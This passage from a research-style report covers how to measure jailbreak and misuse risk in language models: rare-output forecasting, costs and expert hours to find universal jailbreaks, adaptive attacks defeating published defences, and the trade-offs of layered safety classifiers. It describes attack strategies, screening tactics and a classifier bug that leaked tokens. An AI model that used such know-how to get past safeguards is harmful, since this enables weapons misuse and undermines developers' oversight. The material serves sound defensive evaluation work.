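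Forecasts of the risk at 90,000 queries, made from 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all forecasts of worst-query risk, made from tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method is therefore usually informative but sometimes badly wrong, and it provides no error bars to show developers which forecasts are unreliable.

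The comparison method, a log-normal baseline, fitted a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a straight line to the top ten. Its average error on worst-query risk was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the true risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The gap between the methods was largest for behaviour frequency, where the average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude for the line and 3.7 for the baseline. The bell curve mostly reflects typical queries, which seem to be a poor guide to the most dangerous ones.

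The researchers also used the forecasts to plan red teaming. A tester with a fixed budget could generate many attack queries with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one, and had to predict which would find the more dangerous query. Using the forecasts, the researchers chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Their accuracy was 79% when the outcomes differed by more than a factor of 100.

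### What the forecasts leave out

In most of these experiments, the researchers wrote one harmful sentence for each subject and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly that sentence, or a key word within it. This proxy takes a single calculation, whereas estimating the chance of any harmful answer takes many samples. But a model can give the same information in many other sentences, so the true risk is higher than the proxy. The accuracy figures are encouraging, but they show only that the proxy grows predictably, not that harmful output does.

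A smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku used a measure closer to real harm. For each of 10,000 queries, the researchers drew at least 100 responses and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. Many but not all of the curves were close to straight at the extreme end. When no test query reached a 50% elicitation probability but some query in the larger set did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. This measure is also approximate, because a response can contain the key word and still be useless.

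Importance sampling could replace the proxy with an estimate of the harm itself, as Angell and colleagues propose. They took 7,725 paraphrases of harmful requests, estimated the elicitation probability of each, and used a random 30% to predict the worst-query risk among the others. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a risk no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds τ is:

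1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 1% of the test queries are above the threshold, 300 new queries have a 95% chance of including at least one above it. The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. Because the split was random, most requests had paraphrases in both parts, so few of the "unseen" queries were about anything new. The formula gives a probability of zero for any risk higher than the highest among the test queries, so it cannot replace the straight line for extrapolation.

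Both methods assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues studied only users who do not adapt to the model's responses. Adaptive attackers can deliberately send queries from outside that distribution, and changes in how people use a model could also shift it. The largest deployments in the experiments were less than 1,000 times the size of the tests, whereas a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would extrapolate by a factor of a million. In the red-teaming experiments, overestimates grew as forecasts extended further beyond the test size.

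### Rare inputs and low-probability estimation

Research on this problem began with simpler behaviours. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined low-probability estimation as the task of estimating how often a model shows some property on random inputs, when that is too rare to measure by sampling:

P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D

*M* is the model, *D* is a precisely specified distribution of inputs, and *C* is a test that returns 1 when the output has the property being tested for. Wu and Hilton ran their models at temperature zero, so all the randomness came from the inputs. Angell and colleagues instead held the prompt fixed and let the output vary.

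The experiments used three very small models with one, two and four layers (current models have dozens). The rare event was a particular token being the model's top prediction after a string of random tokens. The researchers ran each model on about 4 billion random inputs to find each token's true probability of being the top prediction, then selected tokens for which it was between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for direct sampling to find most of these events even once.

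One group of methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that triggered the token and then correcting for how unlikely those inputs were. The other group, activation extrapolation, recorded the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and estimated how often those values would reach the region that produces the token, without finding an input that did so. Both groups outperformed direct sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation.

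Wu and Hilton nevertheless consider extrapolation worth developing, because importance sampling works only if a search can find inputs that produce the rare output. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. A model with a well-hidden trigger for harmful behaviour might pose a similar problem.

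Their setting differs greatly from a chatbot producing harmful text. The input tokens were drawn independently, unlike those in real prompts, and each output was a single token, which a developer could simply block.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that, in the same setting, searching for inputs often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest events. The paper's own method was generally more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's main extrapolation method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might prefer a method that overestimates, while one with few staff to investigate alarms might not.

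Parulekar and Liu's method reaches a rare event in stages, and Eshra and colleagues use the same principle on models they can only reach through prompts. They studied extremely long responses, which waste computing power. In one test, they sent 1,000 random prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and kept the 10% with the longest responses, all of at least 878 tokens. They made variations of these prompts, kept only those that still passed 878 tokens, and again selected the top 10%, which raised the cut-off to 1,719. Another round raised it to 8,118. Among the prompts that passed this level, 33.5% led to responses of at least 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability is the product of the stages:

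0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 0.00034

This took 3,700 queries. The same number of random prompts would have produced only one or two such responses on average, too few for a precise estimate.

The result applies to the artificial distribution that generated the prompts. When the researchers used a different small model to generate them, some estimates changed by up to a factor of 100, and they warn against treating any of the estimates as rates in real use. The method also relies on a gradual measure of how close a response is to the failure. Length provides one, since an 8,000-token response is partway to 20,000. Refusals provide much less information, because a prompt with a 1 in 100 chance of producing a harmful answer and a prompt with no chance will usually get the same refusal. A tester who sees only the replies therefore can't easily tell which prompt to develop further.

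## Measuring the skill, time and money an attacker needs

A refusal contains little information, but skilled attackers still learn something from the replies they get. They also learn from other models, published research and each other. The formula for repeated attempts does not include this learning.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two attackers each start with a 0.1% chance of success per try. One never improves, and has a 5% chance of succeeding within 50 tries and a 10% chance within 100. The other's chance per try doubles after every ten tries. This attacker has a 27% chance of succeeding within 50 tries and a 73% chance within 70, and is almost certain to succeed within 100. A test limited to 20 tries would barely distinguish the two, because their chances of succeeding by then are 2% and 3%.

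Counting tries also doesn't measure the work that goes into each one. A program can send thousands of altered prompts overnight, while an expert may study a model for a week before sending one message that works.

Cisco, the networking company, tested 15 models with single messages and with attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4, so two models that looked about equally safe in the single-message test differed by more than a factor of two under the longer attacks. Three Amazon models, however, had lower attack success rates under the longer attacks.

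### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider hides in material the model will read, such as an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes. The defences' developers had generally tested them with a fixed list of old attacks, or with a standard automated search that had little computing power and took no account of how the defence worked. Most had reported attack success rates near zero.

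The new team, which included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose the attack it expected to work best against each defence, adapted it and ran it with a large budget. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two of the defences had let through as few as 1% of attacks on a fixed test, but let through more than 95% of the adaptive ones. The team also ran an online competition with over 500 participants, in which human attackers succeeded in every scenario and the fixed attacks succeeded in none. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not just fooled the scoring program.

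Most of these defences blocked known attacks but gave little protection against new ones. For defences that added instructions to the model's prompt, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that succeeded with and without the defence.

These results don't give a failure rate for commercial services, because the team tested each defence by itself and companies usually combine several. The percentages also come from different sets of tasks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. When hundreds of people attack the same system, one success doesn't show that a typical participant could break it.

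The team chose not to measure how much effort the attacks took. It followed the custom in computer security of assuming that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. By that standard, a defence is not secure if a cluster of chips can break it by running for 24 hours. This is a sensible way to find out whether a defence can hold, but a developer who wants to know which attackers will give up also needs to measure the effort.

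### Expert hours

One measure is the time a skilled person needs to find a working attack. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It also compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than 7 hours in the second, about 40 times as long. According to a UK government statement, the testers were the institute's own red-teamers.

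Part of the 40-fold increase arose because the expert found and applied an already public weakness in the first search, but had to develop a new attack in the second. Expert hours measure how hard an attack is to discover, and using it afterwards can be easy. If someone published the second jailbreak and the developer did not fix the weakness, the next attacker might again need only minutes.

The institute gives one time for each model, so readers can't tell how long a second expert would have taken. Attackers also grow more sophisticated as defences improve, according to Davies in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute. If the people who tested the second model were more skilled than those who tested the first, the 40-fold figure understates how much harder the task had become.

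Biological misuse is also among the most heavily defended subjects. The institute often found jailbreaks much more easily for other kinds of harmful request, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. The expert time needed to jailbreak two recent models on the same subject could also differ greatly. The 40-fold increase therefore shows what a developer achieved by investing in one subject, and is weak evidence about the average model or request.

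The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack, but has not published a time for novices. A high rate of compliance also does not show that a novice could use the answers. If an expert costs $150 an hour, the cost of finding an attack rose from $25 to about $1,050. However, few people have this skill, and someone planning a crime may be unable to hire one of them at a normal rate.

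### Dollars per universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, measured the difficulty of jailbreaking models in dollars for its *AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026. It assembled 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. It drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified another 500. FAR.AI also uses these attacks to define its minimum standard for safeguards.

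The researchers called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Testing every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they tested in three stages. They first tried each attack on 8 requests per domain and kept it if it worked on at least 4. They then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and kept those that worked on at least half. They tried all 72 requests only with attacks that passed both stages.

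| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,200 |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert red-teamer used the same components as the random search and did not tailor the attacks to any model, so the gain came from knowing which components tend to work well together. Both methods did best on the same combinations of model and domain, which suggests that the expert exploited known weak points more efficiently rather than discovering new kinds of weakness. The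 expertise did not help against the two strongest models.

The $58 is the total spent on random attacks against Grok divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks found, so it includes the cost of failed attacks but not the work of building the toolkit. At that average, total spending was roughly $3,700. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, explains that the figures measure how hard an attack is to find with FAR.AI's own tools, not its market price.

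An average over 63 jailbreaks can also mislead, because an attacker needs only one and many of the 63 may be minor variations on the same idea. The researchers therefore made a second estimate for an attacker who stops at the first success, and corrected it for near-duplicates. This attacker screens each candidate on 8 requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Candidates that pass get a full test of 103 requests, enough to be reasonably sure that an attack works on more than 75% of requests. This approach costs $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. An attacker who skips the screening and gives every candidate the full test would pay $719 to $954 on Grok and about $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini.

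The estimated cost of a jailbreak depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. For cyber misuse of Grok 4.5, the same attacks and responses give an average cost of $24 per jailbreak, but a cost to first success of $206 with screening and $954 without. Grok was the cheapest model to break under every method, followed by Gemini, so the ranking is much more reliable than any individual price.

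The automated judge also adds uncertainty, because it missed 23.6% of the responses that people considered real jailbreaks. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail to count as universal. The totals for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. The judge's miss rate is unknown for the two strongest models, because the researchers checked the judge on earlier models from the same companies and found no real jailbreaks among the 100 responses they examined from each.

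### Searches that find nothing

An unsuccessful search shows only that the attacker had not succeeded by the time the money or patience ran out, not how much time or money success would have taken. Statisticians call such observations censored. Medical researchers often face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive.

Suppose that five teams try to find a universal jailbreak for the same model. Three succeed, after 4, 9 and 20 hours. The other two give up after 6 and 30 hours. Reporting the median of the three successes, 9 hours, as the typical time would make the model look weaker than it is, because the two failed searches are evidence that a jailbreak is hard to find. Counting the failures as successes at 6 and 30 hours would also be wrong.

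A survival curve uses what each team does reveal. A team counts among those still searching until it succeeds or stops. At every success, the estimated share of searches that have found nothing falls in proportion to the number of teams still active. If *dᵢ* teams succeed at time *tᵢ* and *nᵢ* were searching just before it, the share still without a jailbreak at time *t* is the product over all successes up to then:

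S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

| Hours | Teams still searching | Event | Estimated share without a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | One succeeds | 4/5 = 80% |
| 6 | 4 | One stops | 80% |
| 9 | 3 | One succeeds | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 20 | 2 | One succeeds | 53% × 1/2 = 27% |
| 30 | 1 | One stops | 27% |

The curve first falls below half at 20 hours, so the estimated typical time is more than twice the 9 hours estimated from the successes alone. The method assumes that teams stop for reasons unrelated to their chances of success, such as the end of a contract. If the second team stopped after 6 hours because it was making no progress, it would probably have needed longer than the others, and the curve would make the model look easier to break than it is.

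When no search succeeds, the curve stays at 100% until the last team stops, and the data can only give a lower bound. Suppose that each dollar spent has the same small chance of finding a jailbreak and that the average cost of finding one is *m*. The chance of spending *T* dollars and finding nothing is then:

e^(−T/m)

Setting this to 5% gives *m* ≈ T/3, which is the 3/n bound in terms of money. An attacker who spends $30,000 without success can conclude with 95% confidence that the average cost of this kind of search is at least $10,000.

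FAR.AI calculated its $14,200 figure by applying the same rule to the number of attacks. If none of 1,000 random attacks is a universal jailbreak, probably fewer than 0.3% of all such attacks are. At a rate of 0.3%, an attacker choosing at random would need about 333 attempts on average to find one, and $14,200 is the cost of testing that many. FAR.AI writes that an attacker "will have to spend at least" this amount, but it is a lower bound on the average cost, not on what each attacker will spend. At that rate, one attacker in 33 would succeed within the first ten attempts.

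The paper also gives the same $14,200 whether or not the attacker screens the candidates. Against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a screening attacker would drop nearly every candidate after 8 requests and rarely pay for all 103. On that assumption, the paper's formula gives a bound closer to $1,100. This is still higher than any screening attacker's cost on Grok or Gemini, so the ranking holds, but the gap of more than a hundredfold looks less certain. The paper also gives $14,200 for Grok and Gemini in biology. Because that figure reflects how far FAR.AI searched, it can't show which of the four models is the strongest in that domain.

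### GPT-5.6 Sol

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, some within hours. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, by the security company Penligent, attributes this finding to OpenAI's system card (the safety document that accompanies a model). The jailbreaks kept working through long hacking tasks and did not seem to make the model less capable. By late October 2026, AISI had not published a separate post about these tests or a new figure for hours to a jailbreak.

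The two findings are compatible because the attackers worked differently. FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance and did not change them in response to refusals, while the institute's experts could study the safeguards and develop new attacks. FAR.AI's researchers left out attacks that learn from the target because running them against so many requests would have cost too much, although they note that such attacks are especially effective on the most robust models. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

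Timing may also explain part of the difference. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the particular attacks the institute reported. FAR.AI tested the model in mid-July, so it may have faced safeguards that the institute's work had already improved. Nobody has published a test in which both groups attacked the same version.

GPT-5.5, the previous model, shows the same contrast. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 prepared attacks was universal against it, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the institute needed only six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. At the assumed $150 an hour, that is $900 of expert time. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

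OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1 per chip-hour, this would cost more than $700,000, about 50 times FAR.AI's lower bound. OpenAI evidently did not think a search costing a few thousand dollars would be enough.

### Claude Fable 5

For Claude Fable 5, the apparent conflict is with *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), which counted 620 successful attacks. The study ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful goals in ten broad categories. It counted an attack as successful if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the response as harmful. An open-weight model without refusal training wrote the attacks, and no human expert took part.

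FAR.AI and Franco sought different kinds of harmful output. Franco's goals included insults, misinformation, copyright infringement and bad financial advice, with no separate category for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Only 6 of the 620 successes on Fable 5 were in cybersecurity, the one domain that clearly appears in both studies. Fable 5 did much worse on misinformation, where the two attacks that Franco used on all three models succeeded 21.7% of the time.

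The success criteria differ even more. Franco's adaptive searches generated new prompts for each goal, which counted as achieved after one harmful response. FAR.AI required a single reusable attack to work on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain. Even with prompts tailored to each goal, Franco's most effective attack on Fable 5 achieved only 5.0% of them, equivalent to fewer than 4 of 72. A model can therefore fail hundreds of times in Franco's test without having a universal jailbreak that meets FAR.AI's threshold.

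The results for Claude Opus 4.8 depend heavily on the criterion used. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in any domain, while Franco recorded 1,315 successes, including 289 in cybersecurity, where one adaptive attack achieved 18.5% of the goals. That failure rate is serious for anyone worried about individual harmful answers, but far below FAR.AI's 75%.

Franco's own count also depends on how many judges must agree. For the two attacks that he used on all three models, the success rate on Fable 5 was 2.72%. For the same responses, it would have been 4.45% (about 700 successes) if one judge's vote were enough, and 0.82% (about 130) if all five had to agree.

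The two studies' results agree where their attackers were most alike. Franco also tried fixed disguises, such as encodings and standard role-play templates, which resemble some of FAR.AI's components. These succeeded in 17 of 46,956 attempts (0.04%) on Fable 5. Adaptive attacks by a fairly small language model succeeded over a hundred times as often, though Fable 5 still blocked about 95% of them. Together, the studies suggest that Fable 5 resists prepared attacks very well and adaptive ones less well.

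Fable 5 blocked many attempts by returning an empty response. In the two shared attacks, it returned text for 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among answered attempts, the strongest attack worked about equally often on both models (9.7% and 10.1%). Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against this attack comes mostly from answering less often. An attacker gains nothing from an empty response, so the rate over all attempts is still the right one for estimating the danger. The rate among answered attempts would matter if the developer later made the model answer more often.

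Franco later tested the next version, Fable 5.1, and found a success rate of 8.19% for the two attacks used in both tests, three times that of Fable 5. A single persuasive message, written without feedback from the model, succeeded 7.63% of the time, up from 0.42%. The attacking model had also changed between the tests, so a stronger attacker may account for part of the increase. Someone would have to repeat the test on Fable 5 with the new attacker to find out how much. Even so, a buyer can't assume that a cost or failure rate measured on one version applies to the next.

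### Whether extra effort pays evenly

Franco also recorded how soon the attacks succeeded. His strongest attack had up to three steps, with a chance to learn from the model's replies after each. The first step produced 247 of 477 successes on Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1. (His main results table lists 393 confirmed successes for this attack on Fable 5, and he doesn't explain the difference.) He concludes that attackers gain less from each further step.

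The survival method shows more clearly how quickly the returns fall. The attack achieved 247 of 7,826 goals, or 3.2%, at the first step. Over the next two steps it achieved 230 of the remaining 7,579, or about 1.5% per step. The average success rate per step therefore fell by about half after the first step, as one would expect when goals differ in difficulty. The attack stopped after three steps with about 95% of the goals unachieved. Each of those is a censored search, so the gain from a thirtieth step is unknown.

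Returns may fall in this way only while the attacker keeps using the same method. One red-teamer used their judgement to raise the share of universal jailbreaks on Grok from 6.3% to 77%, and adaptive attacks by Nasr's team raised the attack success rate against defences from near zero to over 90%. The institute's expert presumably spent most of the 7 hours on ideas that failed before finding one that worked on many requests. Because progress comes in jumps, a long period without success is weak evidence that the attacker will also fail in the next hour.

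The value of a jump depends on how many answers the attacker wants. If finding a universal jailbreak costs *F* and each use costs *c*, the average cost of *n* harmful answers is:

F/n + c

If a universal jailbreak takes the $1,050 of expert time from the earlier example and each use costs 10 cents (an invented figure), a single answer costs about $1,050, while a thousand answers cost $1.15 each. Someone who wants one answer might spend less on an automated search for that goal alone. If such a search costs $1 and succeeds 5% of the time, each success costs $20 on average, however many goals the attacker pursues. The universal jailbreak becomes cheaper at around 53 answers.

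This calculation assumes that the jailbreak keeps working. If the developer finds and blocks it after ten uses, the attacker has paid about $105 for each answer and must start again. Developers can therefore make attacks more expensive by finding jailbreaks sooner, which is one reason some pay outsiders to report new ones.

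## How layers of safeguards lower the rate, and what they cost

Extra filters also make attacks harder, but every filter blocks some legitimate users too. A developer could bring the failure rate down to zero by blocking everyone. A low attack success rate therefore means little without the share of legitimate requests that the same system refuses.

### Where to set the threshold

A filter scores each message and blocks those that score above a threshold. No threshold separates harmful messages from legitimate ones perfectly, because a nurse and a poisoner may ask the same question about an overdose. Lowering the threshold lets fewer harmful messages through but blocks more legitimate ones. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the developer needs a filter whose scores separate the two groups better.

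Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 0.1% of legitimate ones. Among 10 million requests, 100 are harmful, and the filter blocks 95 of them. It also blocks about 10,000 legitimate requests, so more than 99% of the blocked requests are harmless.

If the filter used a lower threshold that caught 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked 0.5% of legitimate ones, it would stop four more harmful requests and about 40,000 more legitimate ones. A developer might accept that trade-off to block help with a biological weapon, but hardly to block an insulting poem.

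Anthropic chose a very low threshold for blocking requests to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks despite considering them probably benign, and says that the margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model launched with almost all biology questions blocked. A less capable model answers the blocked requests, so users whose harmless requests are blocked still get an answer, though a somewhat worse one.

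In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on more detailed rules, which cut biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content, but gives no miss rates for the old and new versions. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from better accuracy and how much from a looser standard for flagging requests.

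### Constitutional Classifiers

The trade-off is especially well documented for Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of filters that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic described in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The "constitution" is a list of rules for what the filters should permit and restrict. For chemical weapons, for example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but restricts help with acquiring controlled chemicals.

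A model without refusal training writes requests and answers for each category on the list. Other programs then translate and paraphrase them, and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers add machine-generated attacks and a pool of ordinary harmless text, and train two language models on the combined data. One checks the user's input, and the other estimates, at each token of the answer, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate crosses the threshold. When a new threat appears, the developers can edit the rules and generate new training data instead of collecting examples by hand.

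To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bounty programme, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten. An answer counted if it earned at least half the score of a typical answer from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, but warn that this may be too high because it relies partly on self-reported hours.

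None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, although nine contained answers to more than six. By the rule for unsuccessful searches, 4,720 hours without a success suggest that a universal jailbreak would take at least 1,600 hours on average. This calculation assumes that every hour was equally likely to produce a success, which is doubtful because the group included both newcomers and experienced professionals.

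One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the jailbreak depended on a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer as harmful.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers had deliberately favoured security over convenience, but few customers would accept a service that refused so many of their requests.

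Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that the bounty's goal was a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma's team focused on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert would need reliable help with many steps to build a weapon. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This supports the team's choice for novices, but an expert who is stuck on one step needs only one answer, so Willison's objection holds for such experts.

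### A version that people could use

The team then built a version for chemical weapons alone, designed to refuse fewer harmless requests. They expanded the list of permitted subjects and tried many combinations of thresholds for the two filters, keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false refusals. On one set of real chatbot conversations, for instance, the filters could add no more than 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate.

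Anthropic reports that in automated tests with thousands of prepared attacks, 86% succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% succeeded with the filters in place. The filters increased computing costs by 23.7%. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, they also led to about 19 more refusals, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that was not statistically significant.

These refusals do not affect all users equally. Sharma and colleagues note that the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Filters that cover a broader subject also produce more false positives. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the rules from the bounty, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the filters had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic.

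Anthropic opened the chemical-weapons version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025 and challenged participants to get detailed answers to eight questions. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline. The four shared $55,000. Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day, so the early lack of success may be partly because participants had less incentive to try.

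The participants had two advantages over a real attacker. They learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged throughout the challenge, whereas on a live service it could have investigated people who kept triggering them.

### The successor system

Separate input and output filters can miss disguised requests and answers because neither filter compares the request with the answer. The successor system that Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026 therefore uses an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

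Checking every exchange this way took 50% more compute than the older filters, so the team tried a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one. The first classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because its alarms trigger a second check rather than a refusal.

In the final version, the first classifier is a probe, a simple formula applied to values the model already computes while writing. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate exchange classifier, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to computing costs.

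Paid red-teamers tried to get each version to answer eight questions on the same subjects as the first bounty, and answers had to meet the same half-score standard. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions. The table gives the results from Cunningham and colleagues, with compute use relative to the older design.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused |
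|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final system. The one high-risk vulnerability they found took 30 hours to discover, and no attack got the system to answer all eight questions.

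These counts are too small to rank the three newer systems, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. If the final system had the same vulnerability rate as the separate filters, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding no more than one. Together, the three systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the older design. That is better evidence that exchange classifiers help, although the campaigns also differed in some of their questions, their prizes and the models being protected.

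The reduction in computation is much clearer than the drop in false refusals. Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as 87% lower than the original system's, using the 0.38% from 2025 as the baseline. But the version of the older design that Cunningham's team tested refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The two intermediate systems refused even less traffic than the final one.

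Red-teamers attacking the older design found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates. In the original bounty, a prototype with the same basic design had withstood thousands of hours of attacks, but it refused 44% of traffic instead of 0.073%. The higher thresholds are a likely reason for the difference, although the later attackers also had larger prizes and could learn from earlier attempts.

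A bounty can miss jailbreaks that exist. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### When two filters are better than one

Suppose two filters each miss 1 harmful request in 100, and either can block a request by itself. A harmful request gets through only if both miss it:

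P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed)

If two filters each miss 1 in 100 harmful requests and their errors are independent, only 1 in 10,000 gets through both. If both miss the same requests, 1 in 100 still gets through, and the second filter adds to the running cost without blocking anything more. Real filters usually fall between these extremes. For instance, two filters trained on the same English examples may both fail on a language missing from their training data.

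Sharma and colleagues added safeguards one at a time and tested each combination on a sample of prompts from their bounty. The success rate was about 16% for a model without refusal training, 14% with refusal training, 2% with refusal training and an input classifier, and 0.5% with refusal training and both classifiers. The rate was low even without safeguards, probably because attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filters.

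The output classifier thus stopped about three quarters of the attacks that had passed the input classifier. To judge whether the two make independent errors, we also need to know what share of all attacks the output classifier would stop by itself. If it stopped 95% of all attacks but only 75% of those that had passed the input classifier, attacks that got past one classifier would be more likely to get past the other.

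Cunningham's team looked for such overlap by comparing the scores that different classifiers gave to the same jailbreak attempts. The scores of the probe and an external classifier were less correlated than those of two external classifiers, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with an external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two external classifiers. A developer may therefore gain more from adding a different type of safeguard than from adding another of the same type.

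Adaptive attackers search for requests that get past every layer, so multiplying the layers' miss rates on a fixed set of attacks is likely to underestimate how often these attackers succeed.

The way a developer connects the filters also affects how many legitimate requests they refuse. When either filter can block a request, their false refusals add up, so two filters that each wrongly block 0.1% of legitimate requests may together block almost 0.2%. A cascade that blocks a request only if both stages flag it refuses fewer legitimate requests, but a harmful request gets through if either stage misses it. If each stage independently misses 1 in 100 harmful requests, about 2 in 100 get through. Cunningham's team therefore made the first stage of the two-stage cascade very sensitive, and it sent about 10% of all traffic to the second.

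### How bans limit the number of tries

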